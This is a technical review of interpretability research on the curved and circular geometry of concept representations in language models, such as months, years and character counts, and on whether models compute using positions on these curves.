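It is less clear that the sphere comes from co-occurrence. In 17 million words of general Wikipedia text, how often two star names appeared together had a correlation of only 0.01 with how close the stars are in the sky. Storan and colleagues found a clear correlation in four of 24 astronomy books. All four were observing guides, and they used these for their word embeddings. They suggest that large models were trained on far more such guides. In their simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text would bring the embeddings up to Mistral's score. Another possibility is that the models arranged the stars that way because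 the prompts were about closeness in the sky.

### Shapes that serve computation

The rival explanation is that a network bends a curve because the bends are useful. On this view, the ripples that Gurnee and colleagues found in the representation of character counts let the model use fewer dimensions and let later layers compute more functions as weighted sums.

The bends help a later layer pick out a single month. Suppose the layer needs a signal that is on for March and off for every other month. The best weighted sum of a flat circle's two coordinates explains only 2/11 (18%) of the signal's variance, because the sum has to rise and fall smoothly over the whole year. Adding the ripples that complete two cycles per year raises this to 36%. With all eleven components that twelve months can have, the weighted sum reproduces the signal exactly.

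We can't use this benefit to choose between the explanations, because the ripples would be just as useful if they came from text statistics. Karkada and colleagues confirmed on word embeddings that a linear readout of the year improves with each added component at the rate their statistical theory predicts.

Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two apart by checking whether the shape matches correlations in the input. They trained a network on pairs of US cities to answer questions such as whether Seattle lies north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no cities were correlated. The network still built a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map's directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. Networks trained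 on modular addition form circles under the same conditions. Computation alone can therefore produce such shapes.

This check is inconclusive for months in a language model, because either the correlations between months in text or the need to answer calendar questions could produce a circle. GPT-2 has a circle for weekdays but can hardly do weekday arithmetic, which suggests that the circle comes from text statistics. The curve for character count suggests computation instead, because no word in the text names the count, so the curve could not arise from word pairs.

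A more decisive test would be to train a language model after scrambling the seasonal pattern in its training text, while keeping questions such as what month comes five months after November. The scrambling would have to cover the whole vocabulary, not just pairs of months, because other seasonal words can restore the calendar circle. If the circle still appeared, the need to answer the questions would be enough to create it; otherwise, it would have depended on the statistics of the text.

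An easier test is to measure the sizes of the ripples. The statistical account predicts these sizes from σ, which can be measured in the training text. If computation shapes the curve, the ripples should be larger where a model has to make finer distinctions. Both accounts can also be true, if statistics supply a shape that training then adjusts.

### Quantities without a clean curve

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves in the activations of two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B on four tasks with ordered values. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages. The table task has two quantities, row and column.

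| Quantity | Values | Components, Gemma models | Components, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | 1 |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 1 in middle layers |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 3–4 | 1 in middle layers |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table columns lie on clean one-dimensional curves, while numbers have no coherent curve. A linear probe could still estimate a number's size, with a test R² between 0.54 and 0.69, but the averages showed no clear order.

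The bracket result is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 stands apart, while depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction. A single component would also be enough to describe one isolated point and a tight cluster. The probe for depth classified at least 99% of its training examples correctly, but only 53–57% of new ones. Bassi and Tomar attribute the clean curve to the model's ability to tell depth from the token itself, but a bracket's depth depends on all the brackets before it.

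The component counts also measure linear dimension, so the two or three components for indentation could come from a single bent curve, which the co-occurrence theory predicts. With an exponential kernel and about ten ordered values, the first component can't explain much more than 62% of the variance, however slowly similarity falls with distance. The table columns are too straight to fit this prediction. Indentation is closer, with about half of the variance in its first component.

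Numbers are the clearest exception, possibly because their co-occurrence doesn't depend mainly on size. For example, a four-digit number in web text is often a year, which is more closely related to other dates than to a price of $900. Gemma also splits numbers into digits, which may make the explanation fit even less well.

### Whose similarity the shape reflects

Wurgaft and colleagues' small video model does not use words. Its encodings follow the order of the car's positions in the valley, but they form a closed or nearly closed curve, even though the road has two ends. They attribute this to the frames at the wall and at the goal both being visually distinctive and the encoder mapping them to neighbouring activations.

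The model placed the two ends of the road close together in its representation space, although a researcher thinking of a road would expect them to be far apart. The encoder receives only pictures, never the car's position, so what the pictures at the two ends have in common for it matters more than the length of road between them. A linear probe could still recover the position with an R² of about 0.95, so the model hadn't lost the distinction between the ends.

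The distortions in language models are of the same kind. The years 1835 and 1935 are close in Gemma because they share digits, and "May" is out of place because it shares its spelling with a verb. In Bach's chorales, chords a semitone apart are almost opposite each other, although they are neighbours on a keyboard. Stars near each other in the sky are neighbours in the text of observing guides but not in Wikipedia. In each case, the shape follows similarity in the data the model receives, which may not match the order of the calendar or distances on the keyboard or in the sky.

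## Do distances along the manifold match distances between concept values?

If a manifold's shape follows similarity in the training data, distances along it may not be proportional to the number of years between dates, even when the years are in the right order. Suppose one network places the years from 1900 to 1999 evenly along a curve 99 units long, and another places the year 1900 + k at k²/99 units from the start. Both have a perfect rank correlation with the calendar because both keep the years in order. But in the second network, the step from 1900 to 1901 is about 0.01 units long, and the step from 1998 to 1999 is about 1.99.

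The coordinate u of a fitted curve s(u) doesn't settle the matter, because a researcher can stretch it without changing the curve. Replacing u with u³ gives the same points new numbers in the same order. Arc length removes this freedom by adding up many small steps along the curve:

L = ∫ ‖s′(u)‖ du.

Stretching u changes both the speed ‖s′(u)‖ and the range of the integral, but these changes cancel, so the arc length depends only on the curve. The manifold preserves distances if arc length is proportional to distance on the concept's own scale, such as calendar time.

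### From cosine similarity to path length

Modell and colleagues give conditions under which this holds. They first rescale each activation to length 1, which discards how strongly the concept is present and keeps only its value. Their Hypothesis 1 is the continuous, one-to-one match between concept values and points on the manifold. Hypothesis 2 concerns pairs of values that are close together. If φ(z) is the unit vector for the value z, and d is the distance between the values z and z′, then

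cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²).

The function g must be smooth and must fall as d² increases from zero, so g′(0) is negative. Its exact form doesn't matter, but it has to be the same function everywhere on the manifold.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A vector has a similarity of 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1, and for small d the similarity is approximately 1 + g′(0)d². Therefore

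‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d².

Taking the square root shows that short distances on the manifold are approximately √(−2g′(0)) times the distances between the values. The error in this approximation is at most proportional to d². Dividing a path of length L into n equal pieces gives n errors of at most C(L/n)² each, where C is a constant. Together they come to at most CL²/n, which vanishes as n grows. This proves Theorem 1:

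length of the path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path between the values.

On a flat circle of radius 1, with d as an angle in radians, the similarity is cos d ≈ 1 − d²/2, so g′(0) = −½ and the factor is 1. The six-dimensional loop used earlier to illustrate ripples has similarity (cos d + cos 2d + cos 3d)/3, which gives a factor of 2.16. Equal changes in angle correspond to equal lengths along that loop despite its ripples, because the theorem depends only on similarity at short distances.

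Most of the theorem's content is in Hypothesis 2. If dates a day apart are as similar in March as in October, short distances already match the calendar, and the theorem extends this match to long distances. On a ring, the translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume would satisfy the hypothesis if the embedding uses a limited number of waves. With their exponential kernel and unlimited waves, squared distance would grow in proportion to d instead of d², and the loop would be infinitely long.

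### Dates, colours and years

Modell and colleagues tested the theorem by plotting distances along the manifold, estimated with their nearest-neighbour graph, against distances between concept values. They measured the fit with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. They also checked Hypothesis 2 directly by plotting cosine similarity against squared concept distance.

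The date experiment used strings such as "1st January" and text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns a text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. Concept distance was the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way round the year. Its correlation with distance along the manifold was 0.97. Cosine similarity did not track the number of days between dates far apart, but Hypothesis 2 does not cover such dates. For colour names embedded with the same model, with concept distance measured round the colour wheel, the paper calls a match only "weakly plausible".

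Both results required projecting the vectors onto their first few principal components. Modell and colleagues doubt that the discarded components are noise, since many show clear structure. They suggest that the model represents similarity in a richer way than a circle of days or hues. The match therefore holds for a projection that they chose partly because it produced a match.

Dates could also be unevenly spaced along the loop with a correlation of 0.97. If a day in July took up 1.6 times as much of the loop as a day in January, with a smooth change in between, distances along the loop would still correlate with calendar distances at about 0.97.

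The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small gave a different result. Their order along the curve was almost perfect, but distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years. Recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with

log(2019 − year),

where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale the correlation was 0.99.

After the rescaling, the 1980s take up about three times as much of the curve as the 1910s, and the halfway point between 1900 and 1999 is 1970. The years stay in the same order, so the rank correlation is the same for both scales.

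### Choosing the scale after seeing the data

Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, which weakens the evidence. Every smooth curve fits some scale perfectly, because a researcher can always define the distance between two years as the distance along the curve. A match is therefore informative only if something other than the curve determines the distance between years.

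The formula is simple and its one constant comes from an outside fact, but a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that it fits better than other formulas. Over all pairs of years from 1900 to 1999, distances on the paper's logarithmic scale correlate at 0.98 with distances on a square-root scale, √(2019 − year), and at more than 0.99 with distances on a logarithmic scale that ends in 2030. Even plain differences in years correlate with the paper's distances at about 0.93. These correlations are high because every candidate scale keeps the years in order, so a researcher needs to compare rival scales on the same data.

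In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison using similarity ratings. They asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 and compared the ratings with three distances. The first treated the years as ordinary numbers and took the difference between their logarithms. The second was the number of digits that differ between the two years. The third, like the GPT-2 scale, used logarithms of the time from a reference year, which they fixed at 2025 for all the models. On this scale, the distance from 2005 to 2015 is 14 times the distance from 1815 to 1825.

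The scale with a reference year predicted the ratings best in most models. When the prompts called the same values numbers instead of years, the ordinary logarithm usually predicted the ratings best. Over this range, differences in the ordinary logarithm are almost proportional to differences in years, so its poorer fit to the ratings of years is also evidence against even spacing. The reference year is uncertain. Li and colleagues also estimated it for each model by finding where neighbouring years seemed least similar, and the clearer estimates ranged from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

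Ratings don't measure distances along a manifold, but vectors show similar compression. In three text embedding models, including the one used for the dates, Li and colleagues found that years in the distant past and distant future cluster together. They suggest that years with fewer distinct documented events get more similar vectors. This compression could arise because training text contains much more about what distinguishes 1995 from 1996 than about what distinguishes 1905 from 1906.

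Durations may also follow a logarithmic scale. Gupta and Shenk projected the centroids for their ten time horizons onto the direction of a probe that separated short horizons from long ones. These positions fitted a straight line in the logarithm of the duration with an average R² between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the model. However, ten ordered points can easily reach such scores even when their spacing differs greatly from the fitted scale. For example, the squares from 1 to 100 fit an evenly spaced scale with an R² of 0.95, although the last gap is more than six times the first.

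Gupta and Shenk therefore fitted four other forms, including one that uses only each duration's rank. When each duration is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, rank and logarithm give nearly the same spacing. To separate the two, a researcher could choose durations spaced unevenly on a logarithmic scale, such as one, two, three and four days followed by a century. Positions that depended only on rank would then be evenly spaced, while logarithmic positions would have a large gap before the century.

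The GPT-2 result needs a similar test on new data. A researcher could write down the logarithmic formula, with a reference year for each model, before measuring the year curves of several models released at different times.

### Distances taken from the model's answers

Wurgaft and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by comparing the activations with the model's own outputs. When Llama 3.1 8B answers a weekday question, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. They add up the probabilities for the different spellings of each day and group the remaining probability as "other", which gives eight probabilities per prompt. They then average these over all prompts with the same correct answer to get one output centroid per day.

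Probabilities need a suitable measure of distance, and Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance:

d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) × ‖√p − √q‖,

where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Because probabilities add up to 1, the squares of the numbers in √p do too, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. They fit a spline through the output centroids on this sphere, as they do for the activations, and call the result the behaviour manifold.

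Suppose the model always gives 90% to the correct day and 5% to each of its neighbours. The Hellinger distance between the outputs for Wednesday and Thursday is then 0.76. It rises to 0.97 for Wednesday and Friday, and to 1, the maximum, for Wednesday and Saturday. Hellinger distance levels off quickly, but distance along the behaviour manifold keeps growing because it adds up the steps from each day to the next.

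Wurgaft and colleagues then measured how well distances along the activation manifold and straight-line distances between the same points in activation space each correlate with distances along the behaviour manifold.

| Task | Along the activation manifold | Straight lines between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
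| 5 × 5 word grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 word cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position, video model | 0.99 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the two manifolds are approximately isometric and that straight lines are the wrong measure of distance. The straight-line results still contain information about shape. On a flat circle, straight-line distances correlate with distances around the circle at about 0.98. The correlations for weekdays and months are lower, which is what one would expect if those loops have strong ripples that bend them well out of a plane.

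### How much of the correlation is built in

The high correlations are weaker evidence, because the procedure joins the same values in the same order in both spaces. Suppose the 91 ages had unrelated directions in activation space and unrelated distributions in output space. Within each space, the centroids would be about equally far apart, so a spline through them in numerical order would cover about the same length in every step. The path from 20 to 50 would be about three times as long as the path from 20 to 30 in both spaces. Distances along the two curves would correlate almost perfectly, even though neither space contained any information about the order of the ages.

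The straight-line distances between those activations would be nearly the same for every pair, so they would have almost no correlation with distances along the behaviour manifold. Unordered centroids would therefore produce a very high correlation for distances along the curves and a low one for straight-line distances. The correlations for the real ages, 0.999 along the curves and 0.36 for straight lines, are closer to this pattern than those for the weekdays.

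The correlation can be high even if the steps between neighboring values are unequal. On an open curve, the distance between two values is the sum of the steps between them, so the 4,095 distances between pairs of ages come from only 90 steps. If the steps varied in length by about 30%, independently in the two spaces, the correlation would still be about 0.99, because long and short steps average out over a path.

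For most of the tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues added points along the path between each pair of centroids. They left out pairs of points on the same path because these "would inflate the correlation by construction". But on a weekday loop, the path from Monday to Wednesday overlaps the path from Tuesday to Thursday, so distances between points on the two paths are still made up of pieces of the same few steps between adjacent days. The added points also come from the splines, so they provide no new measurements of the model.

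The word grids have the same weakness, since the researchers supply each word's row and column to both surfaces. The straight-line correlations of 0.90 and 0.81 are better evidence, because unrelated directions would not produce them. In the video model, Wurgaft and colleagues compute the output distribution from the distances between the encoder's activation and the average activations for different car positions. The distribution is therefore not a separate measurement, and a close match between the two curves is expected.

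The correlation for the months is only 0.89, so the two loops can't both have equal steps, and their longer steps don't all fall between the same months. The correlation can therefore reveal a mismatch when the steps are uneven enough.

A control with random centroids would show how much of the correlation comes from the procedure itself. The control would replace each set of centroids, activation and output, with random vectors of the same overall spread and keep the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the correlation for ages were still about 0.999, the published value would not be evidence of a shared geometry.

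If the real correlation were higher than the random ones, comparing individual steps could show why, for example by checking whether the step from 49 to 50 is unusually long in both activation space and output space. Shuffling the step lengths along one curve, rebuilding its distances and recomputing the correlation many times would show how much of the match comes from the number of steps alone. The seven weekdays give few step lengths to shuffle, so this test would be more informative for ages, which have 90 steps.

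The graph method of Modell and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it isn't given the order of the concept values. For weekdays, a simple check is to divide the straight-line distance between days two apart by the distance between neighbouring days. The ratio is 1.8 if the days are spaced evenly on a flat circle and 1 if they lie in unrelated directions.

Even if distances between activations really match distances between outputs, they may not match distances in the calendar, because the activations and outputs could both stretch the same part of the year. The activations also come from a late layer, where their geometry may just reflect the output words. Repeating the comparison at an earlier layer, at a token from which the day can already be recovered, would test whether the similarity extends to the concept itself.

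### Comparing distances between models

Researchers can also use distances to compare models whose activations have nothing else in common. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* gives the example of two image classifiers with similar accuracy. One represents a Persian cat with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048, and the first number in one list need not correspond to the first number in the other.

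One remedy is to describe each item by its relation to a set of reference items that both networks have processed. If the references are a dog, a lion and a car, each network yields three cosine similarities between a cat and these references, which can be compared directly across networks. Rotating or rescaling all of a network's activations leaves the similarities unchanged. The thesis reports that shared references allow translation between independently trained networks without further training. But cosine similarities depend on angles in the surrounding space, so they don't measure distance along a manifold.

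Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare distances along the manifold directly. In their example, rolling up a flat sheet leaves every distance along it unchanged, but Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, gives a large difference between the flat and rolled sheets.

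Their method, metric similarity analysis, starts from coordinates that both networks share, such as the row and column of a grid. For each network it computes

G = JᵀJ,

where J contains the rates at which the activation changes as each coordinate changes. The matrix G gives the squared length of any small step on the manifold. At each point, the method finds the direction in which the first network stretches steps most relative to the second, and the direction in which it stretches them least. If λ_max and λ_min are the ratios of squared lengths in those directions, the difference between the networks at that point is

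1 − √(λ_min/λ_max).

The final score averages this difference over the manifold. For example, if one network's steps are twice as long as the other's along the rows and equally long along the columns, the ratios are 4 and 1 and the difference is 0.5. If its steps are twice as long in every direction, both ratios are 4 and the difference is 0, so overall scale doesn't affect the score.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained small networks to sort points on a square into classes. Networks that started with small weights learned to stretch the square near class boundaries, while networks that started with large weights stayed close to their random starting point. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes analysis, but under metric similarity analysis they were much less similar to each other than networks of the same kind that differed only in their random start.

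The method can't compare the weekday loops or year curves of two models, because a curve can stretch in only one direction. The largest and smallest ratios are then equal, so any two curves score as identical. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino therefore call the method "not insightful for one-dimensional manifolds".

Any open curve can also be straightened into a line without changing distances along it, so two open curves can differ intrinsically only in total length. Comparing the year curves of two models therefore requires knowing where each labeled year falls as a fraction of the length. If the years were evenly spaced, the midpoint between 1900 and 1999 would fall between 1949 and 1950. If they were spaced by the logarithm of their distance from a reference year, the midpoint would be 1970 for a reference year of 2019 and 1968 for 2025. So the midpoint could show whether two models both compress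 the past, but it would hardly reveal whether their reference years were a few years apart.

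## Does the model compute with position on the manifold?

A weekday loop could be a by-product of text statistics that the model never uses to answer a question, even if distances around the loop matched the calendar exactly.

If steering an activation along the manifold changes the output as a different concept value would, later layers read the part of the activation that contains the manifold. This doesn't show how those layers use what they read. For example, a model could read "Monday" from a loop of weekdays and look up the answer in a table with one entry for each day and delay. The table would work just as well if the days were in scrambled order around the loop.

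Computing with position means operating on the coordinate itself. If the starting day has angle a and the delay has angle b, the answer lies at angle a + b, which a network can find from

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and the matching formula for the sine. Researchers found this "clock" algorithm in small transformers trained only on modular addition. It needs no extra step at the end of the week, because angles wrap around by themselves.

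### Replacing only the circle

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

They then edited the activation at the token that names the starting day or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and trained a linear probe to map each day to its point on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. Without the averaging, later layers might still get "Monday" from the rest of the activation.

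Engels and colleagues measured success by the difference between the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer given the new starting day or month. They tried each of the other starting values for every question, for a total of 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer. For comparison, they also replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month, replaced only the five components, and replaced the whole activation with the average.

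In early layers, editing the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation, so the circle's two coordinates carry nearly all the information about the starting day that the model uses at that token. Editing the circle also usually had more effect than editing the five components, but that comparison is less informative because the five-component edit left the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the starting day to the last token.

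The circle from the unlabelled search also worked. On Mistral's weekday questions at layer 8, it gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe, where a negative number means the model scores the new answer higher. When the researchers applied both layer 8 versions at layer 6, the one from the search still gave −2.32, while the trained probe had no useful effect, at 0.03. The plane from the search may therefore be closer to what the model uses.

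In another test, Engels and colleagues moved the activation over a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre. Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle. This suggests that the angle encodes the day, but a lookup table that assigned one day to each of seven sectors would give a similar result.

They also looked for the answer's representation at the last token, but the leading components showed no circle. After they subtracted everything that the starting day and the delay could predict separately, the remaining variation at layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the model may use the clock algorithm or a related one. However, the same circle could appear if the model computed the answer another way and then stored it on a loop.

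### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues intervened much later, at the last token in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either along the fitted spline or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. As the activation moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable day changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

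To measure how natural the outputs were, they used the behaviour manifold, the curve they had fitted through the model's ordinary output distributions. The distance from an output p to a distribution q on that curve is

d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are identical and grows as they overlap less. Wurgaft and colleagues took the distance to the nearest q at each step and added it up along the path to get a cumulative energy. On average, straight lines had 2.8 times the energy of the curve.

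They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a path along the behaviour manifold and using an optimizer to find activations that would produce the outputs along that path. The optimizer could change 32 principal components and was not given the activation curve. They used R² to measure how closely the recovered path followed that curve.

| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, straight line | R², recovered path | R², straight line |
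|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve has better energies than a straight line partly because, between Monday and Thursday, it passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the line misses. Inserting those centroids so close to the output should produce ordinary Tuesday and Wednesday answers. A zigzag of straight segments through the same centroids would have the same advantage, so it would be a better baseline for testing whether the curve's shape between the centroids matters.

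The reverse test avoids this problem, but it only partly recovers the curve. When the concept is age, the optimized path leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The score also ignores movement outside the few directions the curve spans, so the full paths may differ more than the score indicates. Many different activations can produce nearly the same output, and the optimization is not constrained to those on the curve.

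Oozeer and colleagues found further evidence that the spline is not the only natural route. They learned paths from distances between outputs. These paths lowered the energy by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but had higher energy than the baselines for letters and ages. The improvement appeared only with all 4,096 dimensions, not with 64 principal components.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated the output directly instead of an intermediate quantity in a calculation. The smooth transitions also depend on steering at a late layer, since Gupta and colleagues found step-like changes when they steered at layer 2. The results show that the last layers turn positions on the curve into the right words, but not that the model found the answer by moving along the curve.

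### Two coordinates at once

The same method works on the 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words that the model learns from a random walk in its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues steered between every ordered pair of places on the fitted sheet and averaged the results over five prompts. Changing the vertical or horizontal coordinate moved the predicted position along that axis of the grid, with little effect on the other axis. Straight-line steering again made the predicted position jump.

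This matters for the by-product explanation because the grid exists only in the prompt, so training text can't have taught the model that "film" belongs next to "rain". Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the activation geometry constrains the output however the geometry arose. But each word in the walk appears beside its neighbours on the grid, and the model could build the sheet from those statistics in the prompt. The experiment shows that position on a newly formed sheet affects predictions, but not how the model uses the sheet to work out which words can come next.

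### Moving a song to another year

Modell steered an intermediate quantity. The experiment used prompts about the release dates of 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, in Llama 2 7B. At the last token of the title, Modell added a vector for a target year z:

x → x + 100 φ(z),

where φ(z) is the point for that year on a three-dimensional curve from the Manifold Probe. Modell repeated this for 70 target years at each of the 32 layers and recorded the probability that the model would complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target.

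The edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Engels and colleagues saw a similar decline in Mistral, which also has 32 layers. Both declines probably occur because the model has already copied the information to later tokens. Except for targets in the 1950s, the edits hardly changed how often the model answered with a year.

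Modell describes the interventions as having "some success", but they are hard to interpret as movement along the manifold. Each added vector was 100 times as long as the displacement the probe had estimated for that year, so the edited activations were far from the curve. The experiment therefore tests the direction from the curve's centre to each year more than the year's exact position. It also compares steering only with no steering, so it doesn't show whether the curve works better than a single direction for time.

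### Turning the counting curve

The clearest case of a model operating on a coordinate is Claude 3.5 Haiku's use of a character count to predict line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model compares this count with the width of the earlier lines, then checks whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

The current token's activation contains the character count, and the activation at an earlier line break contains the line width. Both quantities lie on curves. An attention head compares two activations x and y by multiplying each by a matrix and taking the dot product:

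score = (Qx)·(Ky).

The higher the score, the more the head attends to y. Gurnee and colleagues passed the probe vectors for every count and every width through these matrices. Beforehand, each count's vector was most similar to the vector for the equal width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. After passing through the matrices of one "boundary head", each count's vector had a similarity near 1 with the vector for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

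A flat circle shows why this works. Let a count of i lie at angle iω and a width of k at angle kω. If the head turns the count by a further εω, the dot product is

cos((i + ε − k)ω),

which peaks when k − i = ε, or when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width. On a straight line, a dot product could only multiply i by k, and the result would keep growing with both numbers instead of peaking near the end of the line. The extra linear dimensions of the curve are what make the comparison possible.

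One boundary head isn't precise enough to track how many characters remain on the line, since the first gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets and respond most strongly to changes in other ranges. The sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances evenly along a curve in two dimensions. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked places with and without a line break correctly 91% of the time.

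Interventions support this account. Removing the count subspace from an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. Changing the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

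The head's weights are stronger evidence than the replacements, because they contain one transformation that shifts the whole curve. The replacement results alone would also be consistent with a lookup table. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the mechanism can be described equivalently with discrete features, each active over a range of counts. The order of the counts still matters in that description, since the head matches each range with widths a little further along.

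### Adding months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solves weekday and month problems by adding numbers rather than using the clock algorithm, even though such problems seem ideal for it. Asked what month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

The researchers studied months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=". For delays of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. To locate the calculation, the researchers first used a trained search to find small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from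 June to December.

Such swaps of the starting value at the last token worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP of layer 18, the part of the layer that transforms each token's activation separately. Just after the MLP, success for months dropped by about 80 percentage points, and the answer could be swapped instead. Plain addition followed a similar pattern, which suggested that all four tasks share a mechanism.

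The month circle was missing where the model combined the inputs. Feucht and colleagues could recover a circle of starting values in every layer at the token that names the starting value. At the last token, they could not reliably recover a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the inputs were combined.

They then copied the result of the calculation from one task to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into any month question should produce February, and this worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three cyclic concepts. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14, not 2 or a month. Such copies gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting an odd "echo" in which the model output 114 instead of 14.

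These swaps are hard to explain with a month circle, because totals of 3 and 15 both mean March and would occupy the same point on the circle, yet they produced different numbers. The swap often revealed the correct total (30 for "twenty months after October") even when the model answered the question wrong.

### Circles of numbers

The model does use circles for the addition, but they are circles for numbers. Each has a period T and places the number n at an angle of 360° × n/T. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums and recovered circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the August example, three of these circles and the month circle would give the following angles:

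| Period | August (8) | Delay (6) | Total (14) | February (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 12, the month circle | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |

Adding the first two angles gives the third on every circle. The total of 14 has the same position as February (2) on the month circle, but a different position on the circles with periods 5 and 10.

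Within the layer 18 MLP, the computation depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period, and each group's combined output points to the total on the circle for that period. Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. For the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 take one reading mainly from the starting value and the other from the delay, which gives the kind of product the clock formula requires.

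To test the number circles, Feucht and colleagues used the probes trained on plain sums to change the total in the cyclic tasks. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This steering shifted answers towards the intended targets in all the tasks, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. They take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

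Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, presents it as proof that networks compute with manifolds. The swaps and the neuron experiments support this for the number circles, though the account describes the steering evidence as incomplete. This doesn't imply that the model computes with the month circle, the shape a researcher would find by averaging activations for month names.

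### What the month circle is for

The experiments are consistent if we separate the stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues edited the circle at the token for the starting day or month, before the addition. If later layers convert "August" there to 8, moving the activation to October's point should make them add 10 instead. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the circle of answers had appeared at the last token. Both interventions should work even though the addition in between uses other circles. This account also fits the circle of answers that Engels and colleagues found at layer 25, which would be a format for the result.

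The model's mistakes support this reading. Most of its errors on delays of up to one cycle came from questions whose answer falls past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. The clock algorithm has no special difficulty with these questions, whereas a model that adds 12 and 2 to get 14 still has to work out that 14 means February.

This reconciliation combines evidence from different models. Engels and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not extend beyond Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues also tested only forward addition, so the model may use a different mechanism for "four months before July" or for the number of months between two dates.

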